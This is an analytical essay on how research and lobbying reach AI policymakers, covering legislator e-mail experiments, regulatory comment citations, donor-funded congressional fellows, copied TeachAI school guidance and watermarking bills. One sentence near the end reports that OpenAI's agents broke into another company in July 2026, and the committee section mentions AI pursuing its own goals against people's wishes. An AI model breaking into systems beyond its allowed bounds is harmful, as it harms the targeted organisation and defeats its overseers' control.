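The evidence that online reach changes decisions is mostly anecdotal. Vance read AI 2027, but nobody has shown that he did anything differently afterward. Managers quoted the 95 percent figure in board meetings, but it isn't clear that any of them canceled a project because of it.

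The AI Futures Project invited people who work on AI policy to play through the scenario in a tabletop exercise, rather than relying on page views. In an exercise, a few officials spend hours on the scenario instead of minutes. This probably does more than a page view to change what an official believes, but it reaches far fewer officials.

Mass video may also reach some managers and policymakers. The AI 2027 video cost roughly $154,000, or $0.11 per hour of viewing. If one view in 10,000 came from someone who decides how an organization or a government uses AI, the first 8.9 million views included about 890 from such people, at around $170 each. A consultant would charge much more for an hour with one of them. But the one-in-10,000 share is invented, and the cost per view from a decision-maker would be about $17 if the true share were one in 1,000 and $1,700 if it were one in 100,000. 80,000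 Hours could narrow this down by asking a sample of viewers what they do for a living and, six months later, asking the same people whether they had done anything about AI at work.

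## What evidence reaches legislators and regulators

People who want to influence officials on AI e-mail them directly, comment on proposed rules, publish reports for them to cite, and sometimes pay the salaries of staff who advise them. Researchers can count the e-mails, comments and reports. Lobbying and funded staff may matter more, but they leave fewer records.

### An e-mail experiment with 7,300 legislative offices

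For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to e-mail all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States in late 2021. They randomly assigned each office one of six messages. Two messages told a story, such as growing competition between the United States and China, or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of a facial recognition error. Two gave neutral facts with a fact sheet. The two control messages only described the think tank and linked to its website. The e-mails also invited legislators to a webinar.

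Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked a link, or registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with the control messages, expert facts raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent. Messages about ethics did as well as messages about the economy. The experiment did not measure votes or opinions, and a click shows only that a message interested someone in the office, perhaps an aide. On a London School of Economics blog, they nonetheless call the stories at least as "persuasive" as expert information.

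The percentages are relative, so the actual differences may be small. If 5 percent of offices had engaged with a control message, for example, then 6.4 percent would have engaged with the expert facts and 6.7 percent with the stories. With about 2,430 offices in each group, the standard error of the gap between facts and stories would be 0.7 percentage points, more than twice the gap itself. The experiment could then show that both did better than a bare introduction, but it could easily have missed a modest advantage of one over the other.

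Expert facts did not engage legislators more than a single anecdote did. That doesn't necessarily mean legislators ignored the merits, since Williams's arrest really happened, and a true story can be a sensible reason to look into facial recognition. A harder test of whether ideas spread on their merits would compare an accurate fact sheet with a misleading story. Legislatures with more staff and money engaged more, so the e-mails did least for those that probably needed the information most. Offices in states that had not yet passed AI laws also engaged more.

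The result fits research on other subjects. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes five randomized trials, each with between 5,946 and 11,212 e-mails about substance use, some with a personal story. The recipients were already champions of the issue, and the headline is again about attention. Adam Zelizer came closer to measuring decisions. In a southern state legislature, he briefed each of about 75 legislators on four bills, picked at random from 16 real ones, and looked at how the information changed their positions. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, interviewed him and called his work an optimistic account of lawmakers. Zelizer was working for a caucus of legislators, which gave him access that an outsider with a fact sheet about AI would rarely get.

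Public attention can also reach legislators without anyone writing to them. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared 4.9 million public tweets about AI from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 by members of Congress. When the public tweeted more about AI in general, or about its economic side, Congress tended to follow. Public tweets about ethics had no such effect. Ethics appeared in 28 percent of Congress's AI tweets but only 5 percent of the public's, so members of Congress probably got the subject from somewhere else.

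### Witnesses and party lines

After their e-mail experiment, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff asked state legislators whom they listen to on AI (*How New Issues Become Polarized*, 2026), and 129 offices ranked seven groups, including companies, academics, advocacy groups and the media. Republicans ranked companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did. On ethical and social questions, both parties on average ranked academics second. Only about 2 percent of offices replied, so the answers probably come from legislators with an unusual interest in AI.

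Two Colorado bills show what academics might contribute. In 2021, ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed a bill on AI in insurance pricing or asked for radical changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academic testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics supported a bill restricting facial recognition, which passed with some Republican votes.

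The academics may have helped, but the bills also differed in other ways. The insurance debate centered on racial discrimination, which already divided the parties, and the insurance bill threatened a large industry that used the software. Only two witnesses opposed the facial recognition bill.

A 2019 Idaho bill covered software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. The bill's supporters first warned of racial bias, and the original version would have required proof that the software was free of it. When opponents called that danger speculative, the supporters argued for transparency instead, and the amended bill passed unanimously without the bias requirement. One of its strongest supporters was the American Bail Coalition, which represents the bail bond business that such software could replace. Despite this commercial interest, the coalition made a good argument that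 nobody could see inside the software.

### What commenters cite

American federal agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and consider them before making the rule final. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal dockets about AI (a docket is the file for one proposed rule or request for information). They removed 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, about four fifths of them from individuals, as well as mass-campaign letters and files without usable text. They then used language models to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664 comments.

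Longer comments cite more sources, so the researchers compared commenters at equal length. Their estimates amount to

expected citations = 4.0 × *r* × (*L*/*L*₀)^1.26,

where *L* is the length of the comment in words and *L*₀ is a typical length. The multiplier *r* is 1 for a company, 2.3 for a civil society group, 2.4 for a university, 1.7 for a trade association and 0.6 for an individual. At the typical length, a company therefore cites about four sources and a civil society group about nine. A company would have to write almost twice as much to cite as many. The gap is widest for research papers, which universities cited about eight times as often as companies did. Companies relied mostly on websites.

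Tran and colleagues found little sign in the comments of what the law professor Wendy Wagner calls information capture, in which companies gain control over regulators by submitting more technical material than anyone else can match or check. But industry also submits evidence through trade associations, which cited 3.3 times as many legal sources and 2.3 times as many government sources as companies did. Counting companies and their associations together would narrow the gap.

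A citation count is also a poor measure of how useful a comment is. A company that reported how often its own hiring software rejected qualified applicants would give the regulator information that no published paper contains, without needing a citation. A campaigner could cite 40 papers for a claim that each of them supports only with caveats. The researchers did not examine how commenters used their sources, so they can't say which of these cases is more common.

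Preprints, papers made public before peer review, made up 42 percent of the research that commenters cited. About 44 percent of the individual preprints later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, and some of the rest may still do so. Relying on preprints matters less in AI than it would in medicine, because a paper that has spent a year in review may describe a model that nobody uses any more. But a regulator who can't judge the research often doesn't have even the limited assurance of peer review.

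More than half of the 779 commenters in the self-citation analysis cited their own organization's work at least once. Thirty-eight of them made 55 percent of all self-citations, about 55 each, while the others who cited themselves did so about four times each. The 38 were 13 civil society groups, ten companies, nine universities and six trade associations. In Tran and colleagues' table, 40 percent of the research papers that universities cited were their own, compared with 16 percent for companies, although they write in their discussion that businesses refer most often to their own research. Sixty-four percent of the companies' self-cited papers were preprints, compared with 39 percent of the universities'.

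An organization that has studied a subject for years has good reason to cite its own papers, but a regulator may mistake those citations for agreement among several groups.

Nobody knows how much influence these comments had. Many of the 40 dockets have not led to a rule. In a study of 854 federal rules that Tran's team reviews, Alexander Love found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments involved no change to the binding text. Agencies may cite comments partly to show a court that they considered them. Other researchers have found that businesses have more influence over final rules than other commenters do. If that is also true of AI rules, companies' comments have more influence even though they cite less evidence.

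### Honest brokers and issue advocates

Tran's team took its title from the science policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr., whose book *The Honest Broker* (2007) distinguishes the roles an expert can play. Suppose a senator wants to reduce the chance that AI helps someone make a biological weapon. An issue advocate argues for one policy, such as licensing AI developers, and presents evidence for it. An honest broker explains what is known about several options, such as licensing, legal liability, screening DNA orders and waiting for better tests, and lets the senator choose. A science arbiter answers a factual question, such as how well current models do on tests of laboratory knowledge.

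Pielke did not consider advocacy dishonest, and a senator can easily allow for it when she knows what the advocate wants. He objected to "stealth issue advocacy", his term for when an expert claims only to report the science while using it to steer the decision. Like the hospital manager comparing two risk reports, a practitioner may not notice what the expert left out.

Tran and colleagues call companies issue advocates. They call civil society groups honest brokers because those groups drew on every type of source. I don't think this follows, because a group can cite laws, papers and government reports that all support the same ban. The researchers acknowledge that their data don't record which policies each comment supported. A better test would be to read a sample of comments and count the options each one discusses. The International AI Safety Report fits the role of honest broker more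 clearly because it makes no policy recommendations. Organizations usually comment because they want a particular outcome, so a public docket is unlikely to contain many honest brokers.

### Think tanks as suppliers

Officials often get their research secondhand. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) traced citations among about 2 million policy documents that more than 200 think tanks and 100 government organizations published between 1998 and 2021. When government documents cited policy documents that drew on science, those documents came most often from think tanks, while the other policy documents they cited came mostly from other government bodies. The pattern held across subjects and was especially strong in Congress.

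A report counts as science-based here if it cites even one scientific publication, which is a generous definition. The data cover every subject, from farming to defense, and end in 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They suggest where a legislator's staff would look for research on AI, but they don't show where staff have looked since 2022.

The same data show that the choice of think tank is partly political. Congressional committees more often cited think tanks that leaned toward the party in control. Left-leaning think tanks cited one another about ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones, while right-leaning think tanks cited their own side a little over twice as often as the other. Reports that cited research were less divided in this way, possibly because research gives the two sides something in common, or because the think tanks that read it are less partisan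 to begin with.

Furnas found in an earlier study that only 5 percent of the scientific papers cited by congressional committees and think tanks were cited on both sides of the partisan divide. A staff member who reads only her own side's think tanks could therefore see plenty of good research and still miss most of what her opponents rely on.

Much of the money for think tanks' work on AI has come from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy has long been concerned that advanced AI could threaten human survival. It gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $55 million before the center's launch in 2019 and $42 million in 2021. It gave the research organization RAND more than $15 million in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed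 network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023).

Both organizations told Politico that funders do not influence their conclusions. CSET added that some of its researchers have emphasized AI's present harms. Even if these replies are accurate, funders can still affect what officials read by choosing which questions to pay for. If nobody gives $15 million for research on faulty hospital software, legislators will find fewer reports about it.

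### Influence that leaves no document

Comments and reports contain only what their authors were willing to publish. A company that cites four sources in a comment may have little evidence, or it may have made its case in private. The best guide to these private efforts is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which draws on 17 interviews with policy experts in early 2024. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, but nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

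The study counts a policy as regulatory capture only if industry influences policymakers and the resulting policy goes against the public interest. It is hard to check whether a policy goes against the public interest, because the study's interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Most of them did not think American AI policy was already captured, though many worried about industry's influence.

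| How industry influences AI policy | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Information management: choosing what to disclose | 9 |
| Status: deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
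| Information overload: swamping officials with material | 1 |

The bottom row is consistent with the finding that companies don't submit large amounts of evidence to the dockets. The interviewees worried more about what companies keep private, such as how they collect training data. The counts need some caution because Wei showed the interviewees a prepared list of channels, and a channel that 15 people recognized isn't necessarily stronger than one that seven recognized.

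One think tank executive said that companies' voluntary practices, such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, were in effect setting the agenda for regulation. The prediction held up the following year, when California made published safety frameworks a legal duty. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details because they know more about them than anyone else, so an official who accepts those terms is already at a disadvantage. This closely fits the credence good problem, since the official is getting free advice she can't check from the companies the rule would bind.

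The popular accusation of regulatory capture is usually that big AI companies want heavy regulation to keep out smaller rivals. The study's definition also includes companies that lobby to weaken rules. Most interviewees feared weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed competition. An economist thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered compared with the cost of training, since a single run could cost a billion dollars.

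Public records show that industry has much more access to policymakers than other groups do. Wei and colleagues cite a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose 120 percent in 2023, and industry had hired 85 percent of them. That year, 77 percent of senior European Commission members' registered meetings about AI were with industry. These records show that a conversation took place and roughly what it was about, but not what anyone said. According to press reports that the researchers cite, some companies that supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private.

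Election money is easier to see. By 2026 the political group Leading the Future had raised $140 million, and Public First Action, which opposes it on AI regulation, held $50 million, according to MF Strategies' *The Impact*, a newsletter summarizing reporting by The Verge. This money can influence even legislators who receive none of it, because they see what happens to colleagues whom a rich group opposes.

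Researchers can also study influence that companies don't document by counting the cases journalists uncover. Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), sorted the ways industry captures regulation into 27 types and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common were attempts to frame the debate, often by arguing that regulation stifles innovation, and avoidance of existing laws on matters such as privacy and copyright. The researchers call on the public to treat capture as an emergency, but they say their study doesn't measure how much of it there is. Breaking a copyright law is also different from influencing the people who write it. Like comments, news articles leave out meetings that no reporter hears about.

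Like industry, people worried about catastrophic AI risks sometimes try to influence policy out of public view. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist with such concerns, sent several policy groups a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties, stressed that it was not a RAND report, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. A RAND spokesman later told Politico that Alstott wanted it kept private because it wasn't final. That is a normal reason to hold back a draft, but about 40 staffers already had this one, and critics of licensing who hadn't seen it could not respond to it.

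### Fellows whom outsiders pay

The most disputed channel is the fellows who work in legislators' own offices. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people who work temporarily in Congress or federal agencies. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created a year earlier. The three senators who led work on AI legislation with the majority leader each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator's fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

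Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the fellows' network would steer Congress toward speculative dangers and away from bias, misinformation and privacy. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to the funding and said fellows should not draft laws on subjects in which their backers have an interest.

Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy official sat on its board. Critics therefore suspected that the network favored licensing because it would protect the leading companies. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that strict rules for the most advanced models would burden those companies and help smaller ones, which the rules would not cover. He and Raji were probably both partly right. A start-up would benefit from the exemption until it tried to build a leading model, when it would have to pay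 for compliance with much less income than the leading companies. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing that June, which also counts against the critics' suspicion. Moskovitz said that any returns from his Anthropic investment would go to philanthropy.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk and did not direct them to particular offices. The claim about screening is slightly overstated. According to an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022, the program would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Senate offices said that the senators made their own decisions. One fellow in the group worked mostly on biotechnology, and another worked mostly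 on a law about computer chips.

The story sounded more sinister as it spread. Lazzaro (2023) told business readers in Fortune's AI newsletter that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington," although Politico had taken many of the fellows' placements from Horizon's own website. The public couldn't easily trace the money behind the placements, so David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure.

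Two months later, Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that the industry was also funding congressional staff. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had paid about 35 percent of the cost of six new AI fellows. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has placed scientists in government for 50 years, ran the program. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised both Microsoft and OpenAI, had suggested the idea over dinner in July, and the fellows were in Senate offices by October. Two of those offices already had Horizon fellows. AAAS and the companies said that the donors had no say in choosing or placing anyone.

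Fellows with outside funding are common in Congress. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) lists programs in subjects such as health, child development and foreign relations. Roll Call reports that TechCongress, which says it no longer takes corporate money, has placed 140 technologists in 11 years. The AI programs are more troubling because they cover a narrower subject and their donors care about, or would have to obey, the particular laws the fellows help write. Stretton compared the industry's program to large banks paying for staff on the Banking Committee.

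Congress relies on such programs because it has few technical experts of its own. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Travis Moore, who founded TechCongress, recalled that as a congressional aide he once had to ask a big technology company to explain a technology bill because nobody in Congress could. A donor-funded fellow is probably a better source than such a company. Moore argues that technical knowledge lets his fellows resist industry pressure. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that technical staff sometimes make an office less likely to support the most extreme regulation, which could reflect good judgment or successful industry pressure.

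Hiring permanent staff would reduce the dependence on donors. When Bordelon wrote, two thirds of TechCongress fellows wanted to stay in Congress, but fewer than a third could, mainly because money was lacking. In the state survey, support for expanding the government's capacity and knowledge on AI was 31 percentage points lower among Republican legislators than among Democrats. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page recommending the institute to donors, says that every fellow who finished the program stayed in policy or public service. Donors see this as a sign of success, while critics see it as extending donors' influence beyond the fellowship.

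Nobody has shown that the fellows Horizon, a nonprofit, places in government offices have changed a law. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (2025), Horizon had by then placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Senator Jim Banks, one of the Republicans, introduced a bill giving American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced chips. Many people who worry about catastrophic AI risk favor such limits, but so do many senators who worry about China, and Banks's office didn't say whether its fellow had helped with the bill. Horizon said that host offices direct the fellows' work. A better test would compare the bills of offices that got a fellow with those of similar offices that asked for one and didn't get one.

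Full disclosure would also be harder than Skaggs's request suggests. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a list compiled from tax filings, shows about $30 million in grants to the institute. The largest, $11.8 million, came from another of Moskovitz and Tuna's foundations. But about $17.7 million came through donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose managers are named in public filings instead of the donors. A senator could therefore look up the institute's filings and still not find out who was paying her AI adviser.

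## Copied rules for AI in schools and for watermarking

Officials without their own AI adviser can copy what another government or a nonprofit has written. Copying is easier to trace than most influence on policy because the copied wording stays in the document. Most of the evidence for how frontier safety frameworks became law is circumstantial, but researchers have now measured copying in guidance on AI in schools. Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, compared 1,539 pages of guidance that 35 states and Puerto Rico had issued for primary and secondary schools. The guidance isn't binding, but schools often treat it as if it were.

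### How to measure copying

Researchers measure text reuse by counting the wording that documents share. Suppose two states' guidance contained these invented sentences:

- Teachers must check every answer that an AI tool gives before they use it in class.
- Staff must check every answer that an AI tool gives before sharing it with students.

A program lists every run of five consecutive words in each sentence and counts the runs that appear in both. The two sentences share ten consecutive words, from "must" to "before," which contain six runs of five words. The first run is "must check every answer that," and each later run starts one word further on. In general, a shared passage of *m* words contains *m* − *n* + 1 runs of *n* words, so the same passage contains three runs of eight words and one of ten. Memon and colleagues used all three lengths. Ten-word matches rarely happen by chance,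 but short matches often happen without copying. For example, lawyers constantly use the five-word phrase "in whole or in part."

A writer can defeat this test by changing a word here and there, so the researchers also measured sentence similarity. They used Sentence-BERT, a language model that turns each sentence into a list of several hundred numbers and gives similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. For two lists *a* and *b*, the similarity is

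Σ*a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (√Σ*a*ᵢ² × √Σ*b*ᵢ²).

If the invented sentences had lists of only three numbers, (2, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 1), the top of the fraction would be 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 and the bottom 3 × 3 = 9, for a similarity of 0.89. The researchers treated 0.80 as a close paraphrase, 0.90 as a near-duplicate and 0.98 as verbatim, so this pair would count only as a close paraphrase. Models like this can also give a high score to two sentences that differ only by the word "not," so a high score doesn't prove that two states adopted the same rule.

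Neither measure can show who copied whom, because both give the same result whichever document came first. One state may have copied the other, or both may have copied a third document or quoted the same law. Dates would help, but the researchers compared only the latest versions, and 72 percent of the documents have no version history. Acknowledgments, such as Wisconsin's note that it "borrowed" material from Washington State, are better evidence.

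### What the states shared

Wyoming used a template from TeachAI, an initiative that writes AI guidance for schools, word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it. It is fairly clear that the states copied TeachAI rather than the reverse, because PACE's *AI Guidance for Schools Toolkit* (2023) dates the first edition of TeachAI's toolkit to October 2023, when only Oregon and California had published guidance. TeachAI also wants people to reuse its text, and its *AI Guidance for Schools Toolkit* (2025) has a license that allows noncommercial copying with credit. Memon's team stresses that it isn't accusing any state of misconduct.

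Across all the documents, the researchers found 6,239 shared ten-word runs and 88 shared sentences with a similarity of at least 0.98. A small amount of copied text can produce a large number of shared runs. If one 500-word passage appeared in four documents, each of the six pairs would share 491 runs, for a total of 2,946.

States also took material from each other, though less often. North Carolina and Ohio built on Washington's model of how students should use AI, and North Dakota built on North Carolina's plan for introducing it. Of the 61 times one state cited another, only eight involved adopting something specific. Oregon, Washington and North Carolina, which all published early, got many of the citations. Memon helped write Washington's guidance, as the paper discloses. Neighboring states were no more likely than distant ones to cite the same sources. The pattern looks more like imitation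 than any other mechanism of diffusion, since the early states had little time to find out whether their guidance worked.

TeachAI appears in 28 of the 36 documents, as often as the U.S. Department of Education. If each source counts once per document, universities, research institutes and think tanks account for 127 of 898 citations, or 14 percent, while nonprofits, advocacy groups and unions account for 25 percent. The 14 percent probably overstates how much research the officials used, because a page of teaching tips on a university website would count as a research institute's work. The documents still differ widely, with two thirds of the 328 sources appearing in only one state's guidance.

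### Who is behind TeachAI and what its template covers

GeekWire reported in 2023 that TeachAI would bring together companies including Amazon, Microsoft, Cisco and OpenAI. Code.org, a nonprofit that promotes computer science in schools and renamed itself CodeAI in June 2026, staffs and runs the initiative. Its other leaders include the online school Khan Academy and the World Economic Forum. TeachAI (2024) thanks donors including Microsoft, the Gates Foundation and the Adobe Foundation. Pat Yongpradit, who led TeachAI, now heads global education and workforce policy at Microsoft, according to NCWIT's *Pat Yongpradit*.

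Companies that sell AI to schools have therefore helped fund and advise on the text that schools copy. TeachAI's *Steering Committee* also lists the two largest American teachers' unions and Deborah Raji, who had worried that Congress was neglecting AI's present harms. Dozens of state education departments take part too, including those of Wyoming, Utah and West Virginia.

TeachAI's *Sample Guidance* is a cautious template. Schools that adopt it promise to review AI output because it can be inaccurate or biased, to keep personal data out of unapproved tools, and not to let AI grade on its own. It bars teachers from using AI-detection software to catch cheating because the software's accuracy is "questionable." The ban is sound, since such software often flags the work of innocent students.

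It also has weaknesses. The first principle commits a school to using AI, so a school that hasn't decided whether to use AI would have to rewrite it. TeachAI explains that generative AI tools "are designed to predict what is right." That is misleading because the tools predict likely text, which can be false, as Deloitte's invented references showed. TeachAI credits ChatGPT for its definition of generative AI, so a state that copied the definition copied a chatbot's explanation. TeachAI's *How AI Was Used in This Toolkit* (2025) says that AI mainly helped with wording.

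The template leaves out AI companions, the chatbots that people use as friends or partners, and doesn't tell a school how to test a tool's error rate. Its advice on cheating includes restructuring assignments but gives no example. Ninety-seven percent of the state guidance documents address academic integrity, but *As students use AI to cheat, state guidelines offer teachers little help* (Altavena, 2026) found that few states offered concrete strategies to prevent or detect cheating.

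TeachAI is not solely to blame, because it calls the template illustrative and "not a definitive model." Only 22 percent of the documents discuss AI companions, and most of those date from 2026, so many of the others may be too old to cover them. West Virginia adapted the template but also warns about companions, so a state can improve on text it borrows.

### What legislators expected from watermarks

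Watermarking marks AI output so that people can recognize it later, which could in principle help a teacher who can't trust detection software. One common method for text uses a secret key to divide the possible next words into "green" and "red" halves at every step, and makes the model favor green words. People who don't know the key choose green words about half the time. In a 100-word text, 70 or more green words would occur by chance about once in 25,000 texts, so a watermark detector can flag the text with confidence, but in a 10-word text, seven or more would occur by chance 17 percent of the time.

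*AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) includes a table that compares common requirements and assumptions in 43 legislative documents with what watermarking techniques can do. The documents are 32 bills and laws from 18 American states, ten bills from Congress and the EU AI Act, covering the period from 2022 to January 3, 2025.

| In the legislation | In practice |
|---|---|
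| Developers must mark everything their AI produces | Very short answers, and questions with only one right answer, leave no room for a hidden mark |
| The mark must record details such as the tool, date and time | A hidden mark in text can hold only a few bits, and the date and time to the minute within one year need about 19 |
| The mark must be permanent or very hard to remove | Compressing an image or translating a text can remove it |
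| People will be able to check the mark (only 2 of the 14 bills that require hidden marks mention how) | Checking often requires a secret key or a tool that the developer controls |

Most marks can also be forged. Someone who collects enough marked images can learn to add the same mark to their own images, so a mark doesn't prove that a company's AI made an offensive picture.

Some legislators used "watermark" to mean a hidden pattern, some meant a visible label, and others included metadata, the information stored in a file alongside the content. Five bills used the word without defining it. A Vermont bill described embedded information that is reasonably hard to remove. A Pennsylvania bill described a mark on an image, simulation or video and required it to cover 30 percent of the content at no less than 50 percent opacity, so a hidden pattern that met the Vermont definition would not qualify.

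Seven of the 43 documents became law: the EU AI Act, two California laws, and one each in Colorado, Florida, Utah and Wisconsin. Five of the seven place duties on people who use AI, mostly when they make political advertisements. California's S 942 requires the developers of AI systems to mark their output and offer the public a detection tool. Florida's law only tells the government to develop standards. Colorado's requires people who use AI in election material to write the tool's name and the date and time into the metadata, which most of them wouldn't know how to do. Most of the 36 failed bills failed because the session ended, so their failure doesn't show that legislators noticed the technical problems.

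Some of these conflicts disappear under a sensible reading. Fábrega and colleagues acknowledge that courts probably wouldn't take the demands for permanence to an extreme, and they count metadata as one way to comply with California's S 942. The bans on removing marks are more worrying. Seven bills contained such a ban, but only Ohio's applied solely to people who meant to conceal that the content came from AI. Under the others, someone who compressed a marked photo to e-mail it could be breaking the law, and so could a researcher testing how easily marks come off.

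As of September 2025, the researchers knew of only Google, Meta and Amazon adopting hidden marks without being legally required to. (Google and Amazon partly funded one of the researchers.) OpenAI had built a text watermark but didn't release it, citing the risk of false accusations, the effect on people who write in a second language and how easily users could remove it. In a survey, 30 percent of users said they would stop using ChatGPT if it marked its text.

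### What copying does to errors

The watermarking researchers didn't measure text reuse, but their examples suggest it occurred. Bills in New York and Mississippi both contain the phrase "generated in whole or in part with the use of artificial intelligence," which is 12 words long and so counts as three shared ten-word runs. Read literally, the phrase covers any photo taken on a phone that automatically brightens pictures. The two legislatures may have borrowed from a common source. Running the schools researchers' test on all 43 documents would show how often such borrowing occurred.

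Copying can improve guidance on average and still make its failures worse. In a made-up example, suppose 36 states each write their own guidance, and each has a 30 percent chance of leaving out an important risk. About 11 will leave it out, but they can see what they missed by reading the guidance of the other 25 or so. Now suppose all 36 copy a more carefully written template that has only a 10 percent chance of leaving the risk out. The expected number of states that miss it falls to 3.6, but there is a 10 percent chance that every state misses it and none can find the gap by reading another's guidance. A template therefore needs more checking than a document that only one state will use.

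A small education department that can't hire an AI specialist probably gets better guidance from TeachAI than it could write alone, and the bans on detection software and on sharing personal data are worth copying. Writing everything locally takes a lot of work. Illinois did so because a state law required it, and the state board of education's 408-page *Artificial Intelligence Guidance* aims for an "Illinois-specific frame."

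### Whether state AI committees catch the mistakes

States could also copy a text and have local experts correct it, and many already have committees that might do this. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found in *Regulating AI* that 31 states had set up an AI committee and 18 of these had published a report. The 18 do not include Wyoming, Utah or West Virginia, the three states that the schools researchers name as reusing TeachAI's template.

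The reports from the other states suggest that a committee wouldn't have added much. The researchers scored each report's discussion of benefits and risks in nine areas from 0 to 2. Across the 18 reports, benefits to government services got 30 of a possible 36 points, and risks got 21. No report mentioned a risk in agriculture. Many committees also described AI as unavoidable and urged the state to act fast. Similarly, 86 percent of the school documents mention preparing students for jobs, often with the same urgency.

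Migineishvili and colleagues then compared the reports with a catalog of AI risks compiled from 65 research documents. Half of the reports mentioned that AI works worse for some groups, compared with 17 percent of the research documents. But only three reports, or about 17 percent, mentioned cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, compared with 57 percent of the research documents. None of the reports mentioned AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes, which appeared in 48 percent of the research documents.

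The comparison puts the committees at a disadvantage because the catalog draws on documents written to classify risks. The researchers also used a lenient cutoff, which four or five of the 24 risks would pass by chance. But chance doesn't explain why none of the 18 reports mentions AI that pursues its own goals. If each report had a 48 percent chance of mentioning it, all 18 would omit it about once in 130,000 times. Some committees may have judged this risk irrelevant to a state government, a position that was easier to defend before OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July 2026.

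The experts a committee hears from may explain part of the pattern. Of the 35 outside participants who informed New Jersey's committee, 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. Kentucky's committee heard from Microsoft and Google, which are both on TeachAI's advisory committee, so a state that consults its own experts instead of using the template could still hear from some of the same firms.

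The recommendations were often too vague to correct anything. Arkansas's committee wanted legal protections against the misuse of AI but didn't specify which misuse, and Connecticut's recommended a permanent committee. One of the most common recommendations was to teach people about AI, including in schools, which would leave the teaching in schools to the education departments that copy from TeachAI.

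California provides the best evidence that local expertise shapes bills. The only two watermarking bills that mention how to detect a hidden mark are Californian, and the state published an expert report on generative AI in 2023, before S 942 became law. But California also has more AI researchers and legislative staff than most states, so the report may not be why its bills mention detection.

One advantage of a central template over 36 separate documents is that an error has to be fixed only once. TeachAI would need only a few minutes to rewrite its sentence about predicting what is right, but states that had copied it would keep the old wording until someone compared the two texts. Only 47 percent of the state documents include a commitment to regular review.
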